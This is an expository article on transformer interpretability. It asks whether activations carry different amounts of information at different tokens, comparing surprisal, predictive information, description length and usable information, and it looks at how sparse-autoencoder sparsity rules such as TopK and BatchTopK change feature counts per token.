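# Does the information a language model represents vary from token to token?

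## Activations, features and the question

A transformer language model, the type behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers called an activation. All activations at a given layer have the same length, whether the token is a comma or the last word of a legal argument. Researchers study activations to find out what a model has computed, and some developers hope to use them to catch dangerous behaviour while a system runs. Whether activations of equal length also hold equal amounts of information is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "amount of information" means.

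### One sentence through a transformer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model takes in and produces. Each token is a word or part of a word. If every word is one token, the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" has five. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of Meta models with downloadable weights. The smallest has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. It uses a lookup table to replace each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the embedding. The embedding depends only on the token, so "cabinet" gets the same 4,096 numbers in a furniture catalogue and in a news story about a government reshuffle.

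The vectors then pass through 32 layers, one after another. Each layer begins with attention, the only step in which information moves between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the procedure. At a given position, each attention head (the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 of them per layer) scores that position and every earlier one by comparing their vectors with the current vector. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of the vectors, after a linear transformation, to the current one. A feed-forward network, or MLP, follows. It works on one position at a time, with the same parameters everywhere, and adds its result to the vector too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the two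 steps of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the activations that enter the layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The name for the running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as simply the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. What a layer writes there stays until some later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

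The next word in the example should be "are" or "were", because the subject is "keys". The embedding of "cabinet" contains no information about the subject, so somewhere in the 32 layers an attention head has to move the plural from the second position to the fifth, directly or through a position in between. After that, the vector at "cabinet" represents a fact about the whole phrase as well as facts about cabinets. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the opening "The" cannot contain anything about keys, while the last position has access to all five tokens. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats the last position as the natural place to study any computation that depends on the full input.

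After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at "cabinet" into 128,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. A sampling program draws a token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the procedure for the new token.

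All five tokens go through all 32 layers, and the model does nearly the same amount of computation for each. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, call this wasteful, since some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026), so 8 billion parameters take roughly 16 billion operations for "to" and the same for "cabinet". Attention adds more operations as the text grows, because each position must score all the earlier ones. In a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, it adds about half a million operations per preceding token. A thousand tokens into a document, this comes to about 3 per cent of the 16 billion parameter operations, and it equals them only after about 30,000 tokens. The amount attention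 adds depends on the token's position in the text, not on how hard the token is to predict.

Some models use more computation on some tokens than on others. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model that uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion parameters on a token, depending on context. Early-exit methods stop the computation for some tokens before the last layer. The more common mixture-of-experts design sends different tokens through different sub-networks but keeps the total computation per token constant.

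### Surprisal and entropy

Two standard quantities describe how predictable a text is to a model. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives probability 1/2 to "are" and spreads the other half evenly over 512 other tokens, 1/1024 for each. The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$S(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If "are" comes next, its surprisal is 1 bit, since 1/2 is one halving. If one of the 512 others comes, its surprisal is 10 bits, since 1/1024 is ten halvings. Next-token entropy is the average surprisal that the model's own probabilities imply, before anything has come:

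$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{<t}) \log_2 p(w \mid x_{<t}).$$

In the example, "are" contributes half of 1 bit and the 512 others together contribute half of 10 bits, so the entropy is 5.5 bits. The entropy is 0 when a model gives one token all the probability, and about 17 bits when it spreads the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000.

Much of the work with these measures comes from the study of human reading. Surprisal correlates well with the time people spend on a word, and *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) also includes entropy because earlier studies had found that it predicts reading times even after accounting for surprisal. According to *Do Cantonese-Adapted Language Models Better Predict Cantonese Reading?* (2026), entropy captures uncertainty before the word appears, while surprisal captures the prediction error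 once it has appeared. In a transformer, the final activation at "cabinet" therefore fully determines the entropy, but the surprisal also depends on which token follows.

Neither number measures how much information the activation holds. A model may be almost sure that a closing bracket comes next both in a nursery rhyme and in the middle of a long proof, so the entropy is close to zero in both places. But predicting later tokens in the proof will still require its variables and assumptions, and attention can fetch them only from vectors at earlier positions, including the one before the bracket.

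### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

To list the information in an activation, researchers look for directions rather than reading its 4,096 coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in the 2021 paper that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no coordinate has special status. A direction is useful if how far an activation extends along it tracks some property of the text, such as whether the subject is plural. Interpretability researchers call such a direction, written as a fixed vector, a feature. An activation is then approximately a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength at that token.

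A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, which seems few for everything a language model can recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks get round this limit by using directions slightly off the perpendicular, because far more of those fit. The features then interfere, so one that is on makes others look faintly on as well. To find out when networks do this, they trained tiny ones to squeeze a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restore the list. With five features, two dimensions and every feature on most of the time, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were mostly off, it stored more than two.

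In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, the packing begins with two features sharing one dimension and pointing in opposite directions along it. The network's last step sets negative values to zero, so when only one of the pair is on, the other's negative reading becomes zero. Errors arise only when both are on and cancel each other. If each is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on for one input in ten thousand, and saving a dimension is worth the errors.

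This arrangement, with more features than dimensions but few active at once, is called superposition. Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis for large language models. They also list counterexamples to the idea that each feature is a single direction, including properties that a model spreads over several interacting subspaces. The usual evidence for superposition is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can have other causes. Treating an activation as a sum of a few directions is a useful approximation, and any count of features shares the weaknesses of that approximation.

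The sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the picture into a measuring instrument. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

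Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero, or some variant of it. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature of the dictionary, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is its weight for this activation. Training in the basic version minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

so the autoencoder pays for errors in the reconstruction and also for every bit of weight it uses, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) works with an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose dictionary has 65,536 features for activations of width 4,096. That is sixteen features per dimension.

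The active-feature count, which papers write as L0, is one of two numbers that summarise how an SAE performs. It is the number of features with non-zero weight for one activation. SAE designs differ in how they choose which features stay active, and some fix the number in advance. Papers mostly report only the average over tokens, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines L0 as that average. An average of 60 could mean that every token has 60 active features, or that nine tokens out of ten have 10 and the tenth has 510.

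Variance explained measures the quality of the reconstruction:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. Scores vary widely within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran Google's public Gemma Scope autoencoders on its own task prompts and found 0.94 at the first of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B but only 0.47 at layer 22, where more than half of the variance went missing.

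This score is also an average, and a few tokens can dominate it, so a good overall score is weak evidence about any particular token. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that a few tokens, always including the first in a text, have activations ten to a hundred times as long as any other token's. Because the formula squares the errors, a vector a hundred times as long can count ten thousand times as much. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for practically all of the reconstruction error. The paper left these tokens out of its scores, which use a version of the formula that does not subtract the mean. For the other four models, leaving them out changed the result by less than 0.03.

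Feature counts also need care because a count of, say, 60 active features is specific to the dictionary of features that one autoencoder learned. According to Barez and colleagues, when the same autoencoder is trained twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features are the same.

A probe is a simpler tool: a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it.

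### Equal vectors, unequal contents?

A language model gives every token a vector of the same width and, in the standard design, practically the same computation. Does every vector also represent the same amount of information, and if not, what does the amount depend on?

Knowing a model's architecture is not enough to tell whether the information it represents varies from token to token. A vector's width limits how much information it can hold but does not determine how close it comes to that limit. Equal computation per token does not imply equal information either, because a layer performs the same number of multiplications whether it adds almost nothing to the residual stream or transforms it.

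There are two reasons to expect the amount of information to vary from token to token. Later tokens have more context, since the first token's vector can draw only on that token while the thousandth's can draw on all the text before it. Tokens also differ in difficulty. *Visual Enhanced Depth Scaling for Multimodal Latent Reasoning* (2026) contrasts the "the" in "the cat sat" with a token that takes several steps of reasoning. However, an easy token's vector may still hold a lot of information. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for the layers to write to, and they believe that part of the space often holds information for use at other tokens. For example, the model may use the vector at a comma to store a summary of the preceding clause. How hard a token is to predict may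 therefore not match how much information its vector holds, so the two need to be measured separately.

The answer determines what a fixed-size tool for reading activations misses. The autoencoders in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use exactly 64 features for every activation. Suppose that the vector at an opening "The" needs 5 features and the vector at the end of a long argument needs 300. The tool then uses 59 features on unimportant detail in the first vector and leaves out 236 features of the second, which a reader would most want described. A safety monitor that gives each activation the same small number of words or operations runs the same risk. If the vectors instead needed 60 and 70 features, the tool would miss very little, and a more flexible one would be unnecessary. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that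 using a fixed count means assuming that all activations consist of the same number of units.

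## What "amount of information" can mean

Suppose a text opens with ten random digits and a note that they will be repeated at the end, then runs through the alphabet several times, and finally repeats the digits. Each random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the ten carry about 33 bits. A model that predicts this text well has a surprisal of about 3.3 bits at each digit the first time, and close to zero through the alphabet and the repeated digits. The activation at a letter "m" halfway through could hold 33 bits, far more, or next to nothing, depending on whether we measure the text that produced it, the part of that text that matters later, the length of a description of the vector, or what a particular reader can extract from it.

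### The content of the text so far

With the model fixed, an activation is a function of the tokens up to and including its own, so it cannot hold more information than they do. Measured by the model's own probabilities, that amount is the sum of the surprisals:

$$-\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} S(x_i).$$

No term is negative, so the total never falls. In the example, it rises by 33 bits over the digits and then by almost nothing over the alphabet.

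Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard conditions, with probability one, any two different prompts give different final activations at the last token. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. Several steps in a transformer do merge different inputs (normalisation, for instance, gives nearly the same output for a vector and for a copy twice as long), and researchers had often assumed that different texts would sometimes end in the same vector, which would mean that an activation could hold less information than the text. The theorem assumes a transformer built from real-analytic functions (very smooth ones, which a power series describes around every point), a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum length. It also assumes that the starting parameters come from a random distribution with a density,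 and that training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single setting of the parameters that separates the prompts rules out the first case. One example is a setting in which an attention head at the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Parameters drawn at random therefore have probability zero of producing a collision, where both prompts get the same vector. Gradient steps do not map a region of parameters that has volume to one that has none, so training does not create collisions either. Someone can still create one deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding.

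Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

"Invertible" is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it is different. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until the computed activation matches the observed one, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it recovered every token of 20-token prompts in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the activations at all positions, so it has only one new token to identify at each step. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the activations at all positions. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone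 is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues left that problem open.

The theorem also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited decimals. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) points out that the proof does not cover clipping or low-precision updates during training. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions, and rounding to 4 bits produced a few. The prompts that were hardest to tell apart also lay closer together, per differing token, when contexts were longer.

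With a fixed number of bits per coordinate, collisions become unavoidable at some length. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the bound

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|},$$

where $d$ is the width of the vector, $b$ the number of bits per coordinate and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits, the vector has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 16.97 bits if all tokens are equally likely, which gives about 3,860 tokens. Beyond that length there are more token sequences than vectors, so some sequences must share one. Most of those sequences are gibberish. If ordinary prose cost 3 bits per token, 65,536 bits would cover nearly 22,000 tokens of it.

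Kuratov and colleagues tested how much of this capacity a model can use. They froze a model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and optimised that vector separately for each text until the model reproduced the text. For Llama 3.1 8B this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books, with at least 99 per cent of tokens correct, and for 792 tokens of random words. Although the longest book passages had about twice as many tokens, the vector lowered the total surprisal of the text by similar amounts, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. The limit is thus more on a text's unpredictable content than on its length, and it is far below 65,536 bits. However, an optimiser searched for these input vectors, whereas ordinary activations are computed in a single pass without being optimised to reproduce a text.

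By contrast, a decoder trained on ordinary activations recovers little of a long input. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained a second network to rebuild the input from the final activation at the last token. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, this decoder recovered 35 per cent of the tokens when the input had 16, 11 per cent when it had 64, and 5 per cent when it had 512. Even the last figure overstates how much of the input the activation preserves. In a separate comparison on small transformers with 512-token inputs, the decoder recovered 5.0 per cent of the tokens from a model trained to predict the next token and 4.7 per cent from one with random weights. It recovered a third of the tokens when the model had been trained to reproduce its input.

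Badger's explanation is that predicting one token usually requires only a few earlier ones, so training doesn't push a model to pack the whole text into one vector. Alternatively, the decoder may be too weak to recover all the information in the vector. Badger tested the decoder on models known to store their input and found that it didn't seriously underestimate what they stored, but those models had learned to arrange their vectors for decoding, so the test covers only the favourable case. Under either explanation, a vector can be different for every text without anyone being able to read the text from it.

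### Predictive information

Much of a text has no bearing on what follows. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the average number of bits that the past of a sequence provides about its future:

$$I_{\mathrm{pred}} = \left\langle \log_2 \frac{P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})}{P(\text{future})} \right\rangle = S(\text{past}) + S(\text{future}) - S(\text{past and future}),$$

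where the angle brackets stand for an average over all pasts and futures and $S$ is entropy. When the statistics of a sequence do not change over time, its entropy grows roughly in proportion to its length. The proportional parts cancel in the formula, and what remains grows more slowly. A repeating pattern yields a fixed amount, since an observer who knows where in the cycle the sequence stands can predict everything. If there is a rule with $K$ unknown parameters to learn, predictive information grows like $\tfrac{K}{2}\log_2 N$ after $N$ observations. In every case it becomes a vanishing fraction of the total information observed.

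Unlike the content of the text, predictive information can fall. In the ten-digit text, it rises by 3.3 bits with each digit and stays at 33 bits through the alphabet, not counting the few bits that specify the current position in the alphabet. It then falls by 3.3 bits as each digit is repeated, because that digit is no longer needed to predict the rest. Surprisal is near zero throughout the alphabet and the repetition, so it reflects neither the 33 bits nor their decline.

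Does a transformer put this kind of information into its activations? Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested the idea on artificial sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model is a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols and can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state, called a belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ the matrix of probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing $x$ is

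$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next symbol is the random one and that 0 and 1 follow it. After "10", the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but because the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit, in which case 0 comes next, or the start of the cycle, in which case 1 does. The belief states after "01" and "10" therefore differ even though the next-token predictions are identical, and a model that kept only the prediction would do worse a few symbols later.

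Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences and fitted a linear map from activations to belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the map recovered a fractal arrangement of beliefs from the final layer, whose activations had 64 coordinates. The pattern vanished when the researchers shuffled the pairing of activations and beliefs. A second process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but only poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). For this process, the full arrangement appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all layers, so reading one layer can miss predictive information that the model has at that token.

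These machines had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues expect that belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so that a model could represent them only in compressed form. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested full-size language models, but still on artificial sequences, which were generated by hidden Markov models and given in the prompt. A linear map again recovered the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

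How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed groups of activations into coarse codes and measured how much information the codes before an answer shared with later codes. The states before the output shared information with tokens well beyond the next one when the task required looking ahead, but the shared information was concentrated near the next token when local syntax was enough.

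### Description length at a stated error

An activation is also just a list of numbers, and one can ask how many bits it takes to send the list to somebody else. The answer depends on how large an error the receiver accepts and on the code that the two sides share. For a normally distributed number with variance $\sigma^2$ and a permitted mean squared error $D$, the shortest possible code takes on average

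$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

bits if $\sigma^2$ is larger than $D$, and none otherwise. Halving the typical error divides $D$ by four and so costs one more bit. In an activation with 4,096 independently varying coordinates, that is 4,096 more bits for the same vector.

The figures for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, vary widely. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) reports that describing an activation takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per coordinate, but 1,405 bits as a list of a sparse autoencoder's active features and their weights. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) measures error by its effect on the model's predictions. At one point in the network, activations compressed to 150 bits per token predicted text as well as the uncompressed activations, which took 12,288 bits. Activations from deeper layers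 needed more bits for the same quality. A receiver with its own copy of GPT-2 would not need the activations, because it could recompute every vector exactly from the text, which takes at most 16 bits per token.

Two codes can take different numbers of bits to describe the same activations with the same error. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) encoded an image model's activations with a standard sparse autoencoder and with a code that activates features in blocks, and the block code consistently took fewer bits.

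For a fixed code and permitted error, description length can rise or fall at every token, because it depends on the current vector, not on the length of the preceding text. Description length also gives a precise sense in which the activation at "m" may lack the digits. By the injectivity theorem, changing a digit almost surely changes that vector, but if the change is well below the permitted error, the description can omit the digits and stay within that error.

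### Usable information

Anyone who reads activations has limited means: a linear probe, a small network, a few hours of computing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that a reader may use, $X$ the thing the reader sees and $Y$ what the reader wants to know. Then

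$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average surprisal that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves on $Y$ with $X$ in view, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ the lowest it achieves without.

Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the cipher text as from the plain text, but anyone else can learn almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create information in the classical sense. Similarly, a transformer layer may add no new information about the text but still make a property, such as the plural subject in "The keys to the cabinet", much easier to extract.

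*Conditional probing* (2021) explains that two representations are equally useful to an unlimited reader whenever each determines the other. Because the map from text to last activation is injective, such a reader gets exactly as much from the last activation as from the text. Classical information is therefore a poor measure for comparing tokens, since an activation that stores the digits in plain form and one that stores them in its last decimal places both contain 33 bits.

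The amount of information in a text also depends on the reader. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short key into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Ten thousand digits from such a generator contain about 33,000 bits for any observer with realistic computing power, but little more than the length of the key for an observer with unlimited computing power.

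Usable information is an average over many cases, but it can also be defined for a single case, as the number of bits by which seeing $x$ lowers the reader's surprisal at the correct answer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this number can be negative when the reader would have predicted the answer better without $x$. The number still depends on the choice of reader and question, and changing either can reverse the ranking of two activations.

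### Leaving the digits at earlier positions

A recurrent network, the older design that passes a single state from token to token, would have to carry all 33 bits through the alphabet, because it could not recover anything it dropped. A transformer doesn't have to do this, because the activations at the ten digit positions remain available and attention can fetch from them when the digits are due. Shai and colleagues make the same distinction. A known theorem implies that the state of a recurrent network that predicts optimally must contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. They only hypothesize that the same is true of transformers, when all the layers at a position are taken together.

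The task requires only that each digit be usable just before it is repeated, so no activation after the tenth digit has to hold all ten in usable form. Just before the first digit is repeated, the model must give it nearly all the probability. The unembedding and softmax are a simple reader of the final activation, so 3.3 bits about that digit must be usable there. The same holds for the second digit one token later. Usable information about the fourth digit, for example, can therefore be 3.3 bits where the digit first appears, close to zero at "m", and 3.3 bits again just before it is repeated.

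A model may still copy the digits forward, and only measurement can show whether it does. But a probe that finds no digits at "m" would not show that the model has lost them. The predictive information at that token is therefore 33 bits if we count all the model's stored activations, and possibly far less if we count only the single vector.

### Entropy belongs to a set of activations

Some methods report an entropy in bits for a layer and a position. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network that turns each activation into a long string of zeros and ones and rebuilds the activation from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises entries that vary together or add entropy. The method estimates entropy from how often each entry is 1 across a whole collection of activations, so the result does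 not measure the information in a single token. The estimate was accurate on artificial vectors made by switching $r$ directions on or off at random, whose true entropy is $r$ bits.

Cho and colleagues then ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2 1B and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. The entropy rose with position and then levelled off. In deeper layers it levelled off later and at a higher value. They take this to mean that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, beyond which the model discards or distorts older information.

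The entropy describes how much the activations at one position vary across sentences, so the same vector can belong to sets with very different entropies. For example, across all ten billion versions of the ten-digit text, one for each string of digits, the activations at "m" have an entropy of 33 bits if no two coincide. Across a thousand copies of one version, the entropy is zero, although that version's activation at "m" is the same vector in both sets. The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations has the same limitation. Mutual information is also an average over a set, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say their method cannot interpret individual prompts.

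Sample size also affects what an estimate means. An 18-bit index can identify any vector in a sample of 262,144, so an estimate above 18 bits describes a wider population rather than the sample itself. The autoencoder models that population by treating its entries as independent.

A second experiment by Cho and colleagues shows how easy it is to read too much into the entropy. They gave the model a sentiment-classification task with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and measured the entropy at the last token, where the model must answer. More examples made the prompts longer but the entropy lower. They conclude that the examples work by removing information irrelevant to the task. But the measurement shows only that the final activations became more alike from prompt to prompt, which would also happen if the same knowledge of the task dominated each vector.

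## The number of features active at a token

Entropy describes a collection of activations, but a sparse autoencoder's active features can be counted for a single vector, so researchers can compare the count from one token to the next. Bussmann and colleagues took its wide variation as evidence that some activations contain more information than others. However, the count also depends on the autoencoder's rule for switching features off, so the same vector can have two active features under one rule and four under another.

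### Rules for switching features off

The encoder starts by giving every feature in the dictionary a score, $z = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. A rule then turns the scores into weights and sets most of them to zero. The oldest designs use the ReLU function, which keeps every positive score:

$$f_i = \max(0, z_i).$$

This formula doesn't limit how many features stay on, but a training penalty on their total weight, called L1, keeps the number low by pushing most scores below zero. Because L1 penalizes total weight rather than the number of active features, it also shrinks the weights of features that should stay on, which makes the reconstruction worse.

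JumpReLU, the rule in Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the thresholds and penalises the number of active features. This count changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow, and training uses an approximate one. With either kind of penalty, researchers can't set the average count directly, so they train several autoencoders with penalties of different strengths and pick the one whose average is closest to the count they want.

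TopK removes that search. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) kept the $k$ largest scores for each token and set the rest to zero, which left reconstruction error as the main thing to minimise. With the same number of active features, their autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2 Small's activations better than ReLU autoencoders did. They also trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. But TopK gives every token the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the end of a proof. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and thought it would be better to constrain only the average.

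Two projects in 2024 independently let the number of active features vary from token to token. BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, takes a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores in the whole batch, regardless of token. Ayonrinde (2024) calls practically the same rule Mutual Choice in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. Tokens therefore get $k$ features on average, but a single token can get more or fewer.

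Sharing a budget makes a token's count depend on its neighbours in the batch, which is awkward once training is over. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving score in each of a number of batches and average these into one global threshold:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\min\{f_{ij}(X) : f_{ij}(X) > 0\}\right],$$

where $f_{ij}(X)$ is the weight of feature $j$ at token $i$ in batch $X$. In use, the autoencoder zeroes every score below $\theta$. It has then become a JumpReLU autoencoder with the same threshold for all features.

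A small batch shows how much the rules differ. Take three tokens and a dictionary of six features, with these scores:

| Token | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 5.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| "keys" | −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| "cabinet" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

The rules leave the following numbers of features on:

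| Rule | "The" | "keys" | "cabinet" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.5 for feature 3, 1.0 for the others) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| TopK, $k=2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| BatchTopK or Mutual Choice, average of 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

TopK keeps a score of 0.3 at "The" and drops 1.8 and 1.5 at "cabinet". BatchTopK spends the same six places on the six largest scores, the lowest of which is 1.5. If all three tokens had scores like those of "cabinet", BatchTopK would leave each of them with two features during training, while a global threshold of 1.5 would leave each with four in use. (In practice each rule also produces its own dictionary, so the scores would differ as well.)

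### From one active feature to more than eighty

In December 2024, Bussmann and colleagues published the distribution of the number of active features per token for one of their BatchTopK autoencoders. Some tokens had one and others had more than 80. The beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before every text, produced a separate peak at the low end. They concluded that this token's activation contains little information, and that TopK's fixed count is too restrictive.

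The conclusion about the marker is right in one sense. Nothing comes before the marker, so its activation is always the same vector, and a receiver who knows that vector needs no further description of it. But the number of active features doesn't measure this reliably. Ayonrinde's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small used about ten features for the marker, and the paper notes that an ideal autoencoder would need one. The high count comes from the autoencoders' dictionary, not from any variation in the vector.

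The marker is also unrepresentative of ordinary tokens. Ayonrinde's distribution has two peaks. The lower one consists of beginning-of-sequence tokens, and most other tokens are near the main peak. Using fewer features at the marker also frees few for the rest of the text. Bussmann and colleagues cut their training texts to at most 128 tokens. If a TopK autoencoder with $k=32$ could move all 32 features from the first position of a full-length text to the other 127 tokens, each would gain about a quarter of a feature on average. The spread among ordinary tokens is therefore the interesting part of the finding, but a histogram can't show why it occurs.

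### Converting counts to bits

A count of features becomes a description length once it has a price per feature. A sender has to say which $L_0$ of the $D$ features in the dictionary are on, and then give each weight to $B$ bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{D}{L_0} + B\,L_0.$$

Bussmann and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B. With 8 bits per weight, one active feature costs 14 bits for its name and 8 for its weight, 22 in all. Eighty features cost about 725 bits for the names and 640 for the weights, or 1,365. A spread from one feature to 80 would thus be a 62-fold spread in bits. Under TopK with $k=32$, every token costs about 586. (Stating how many features are on adds at most another 14 or so bits when the number varies.)

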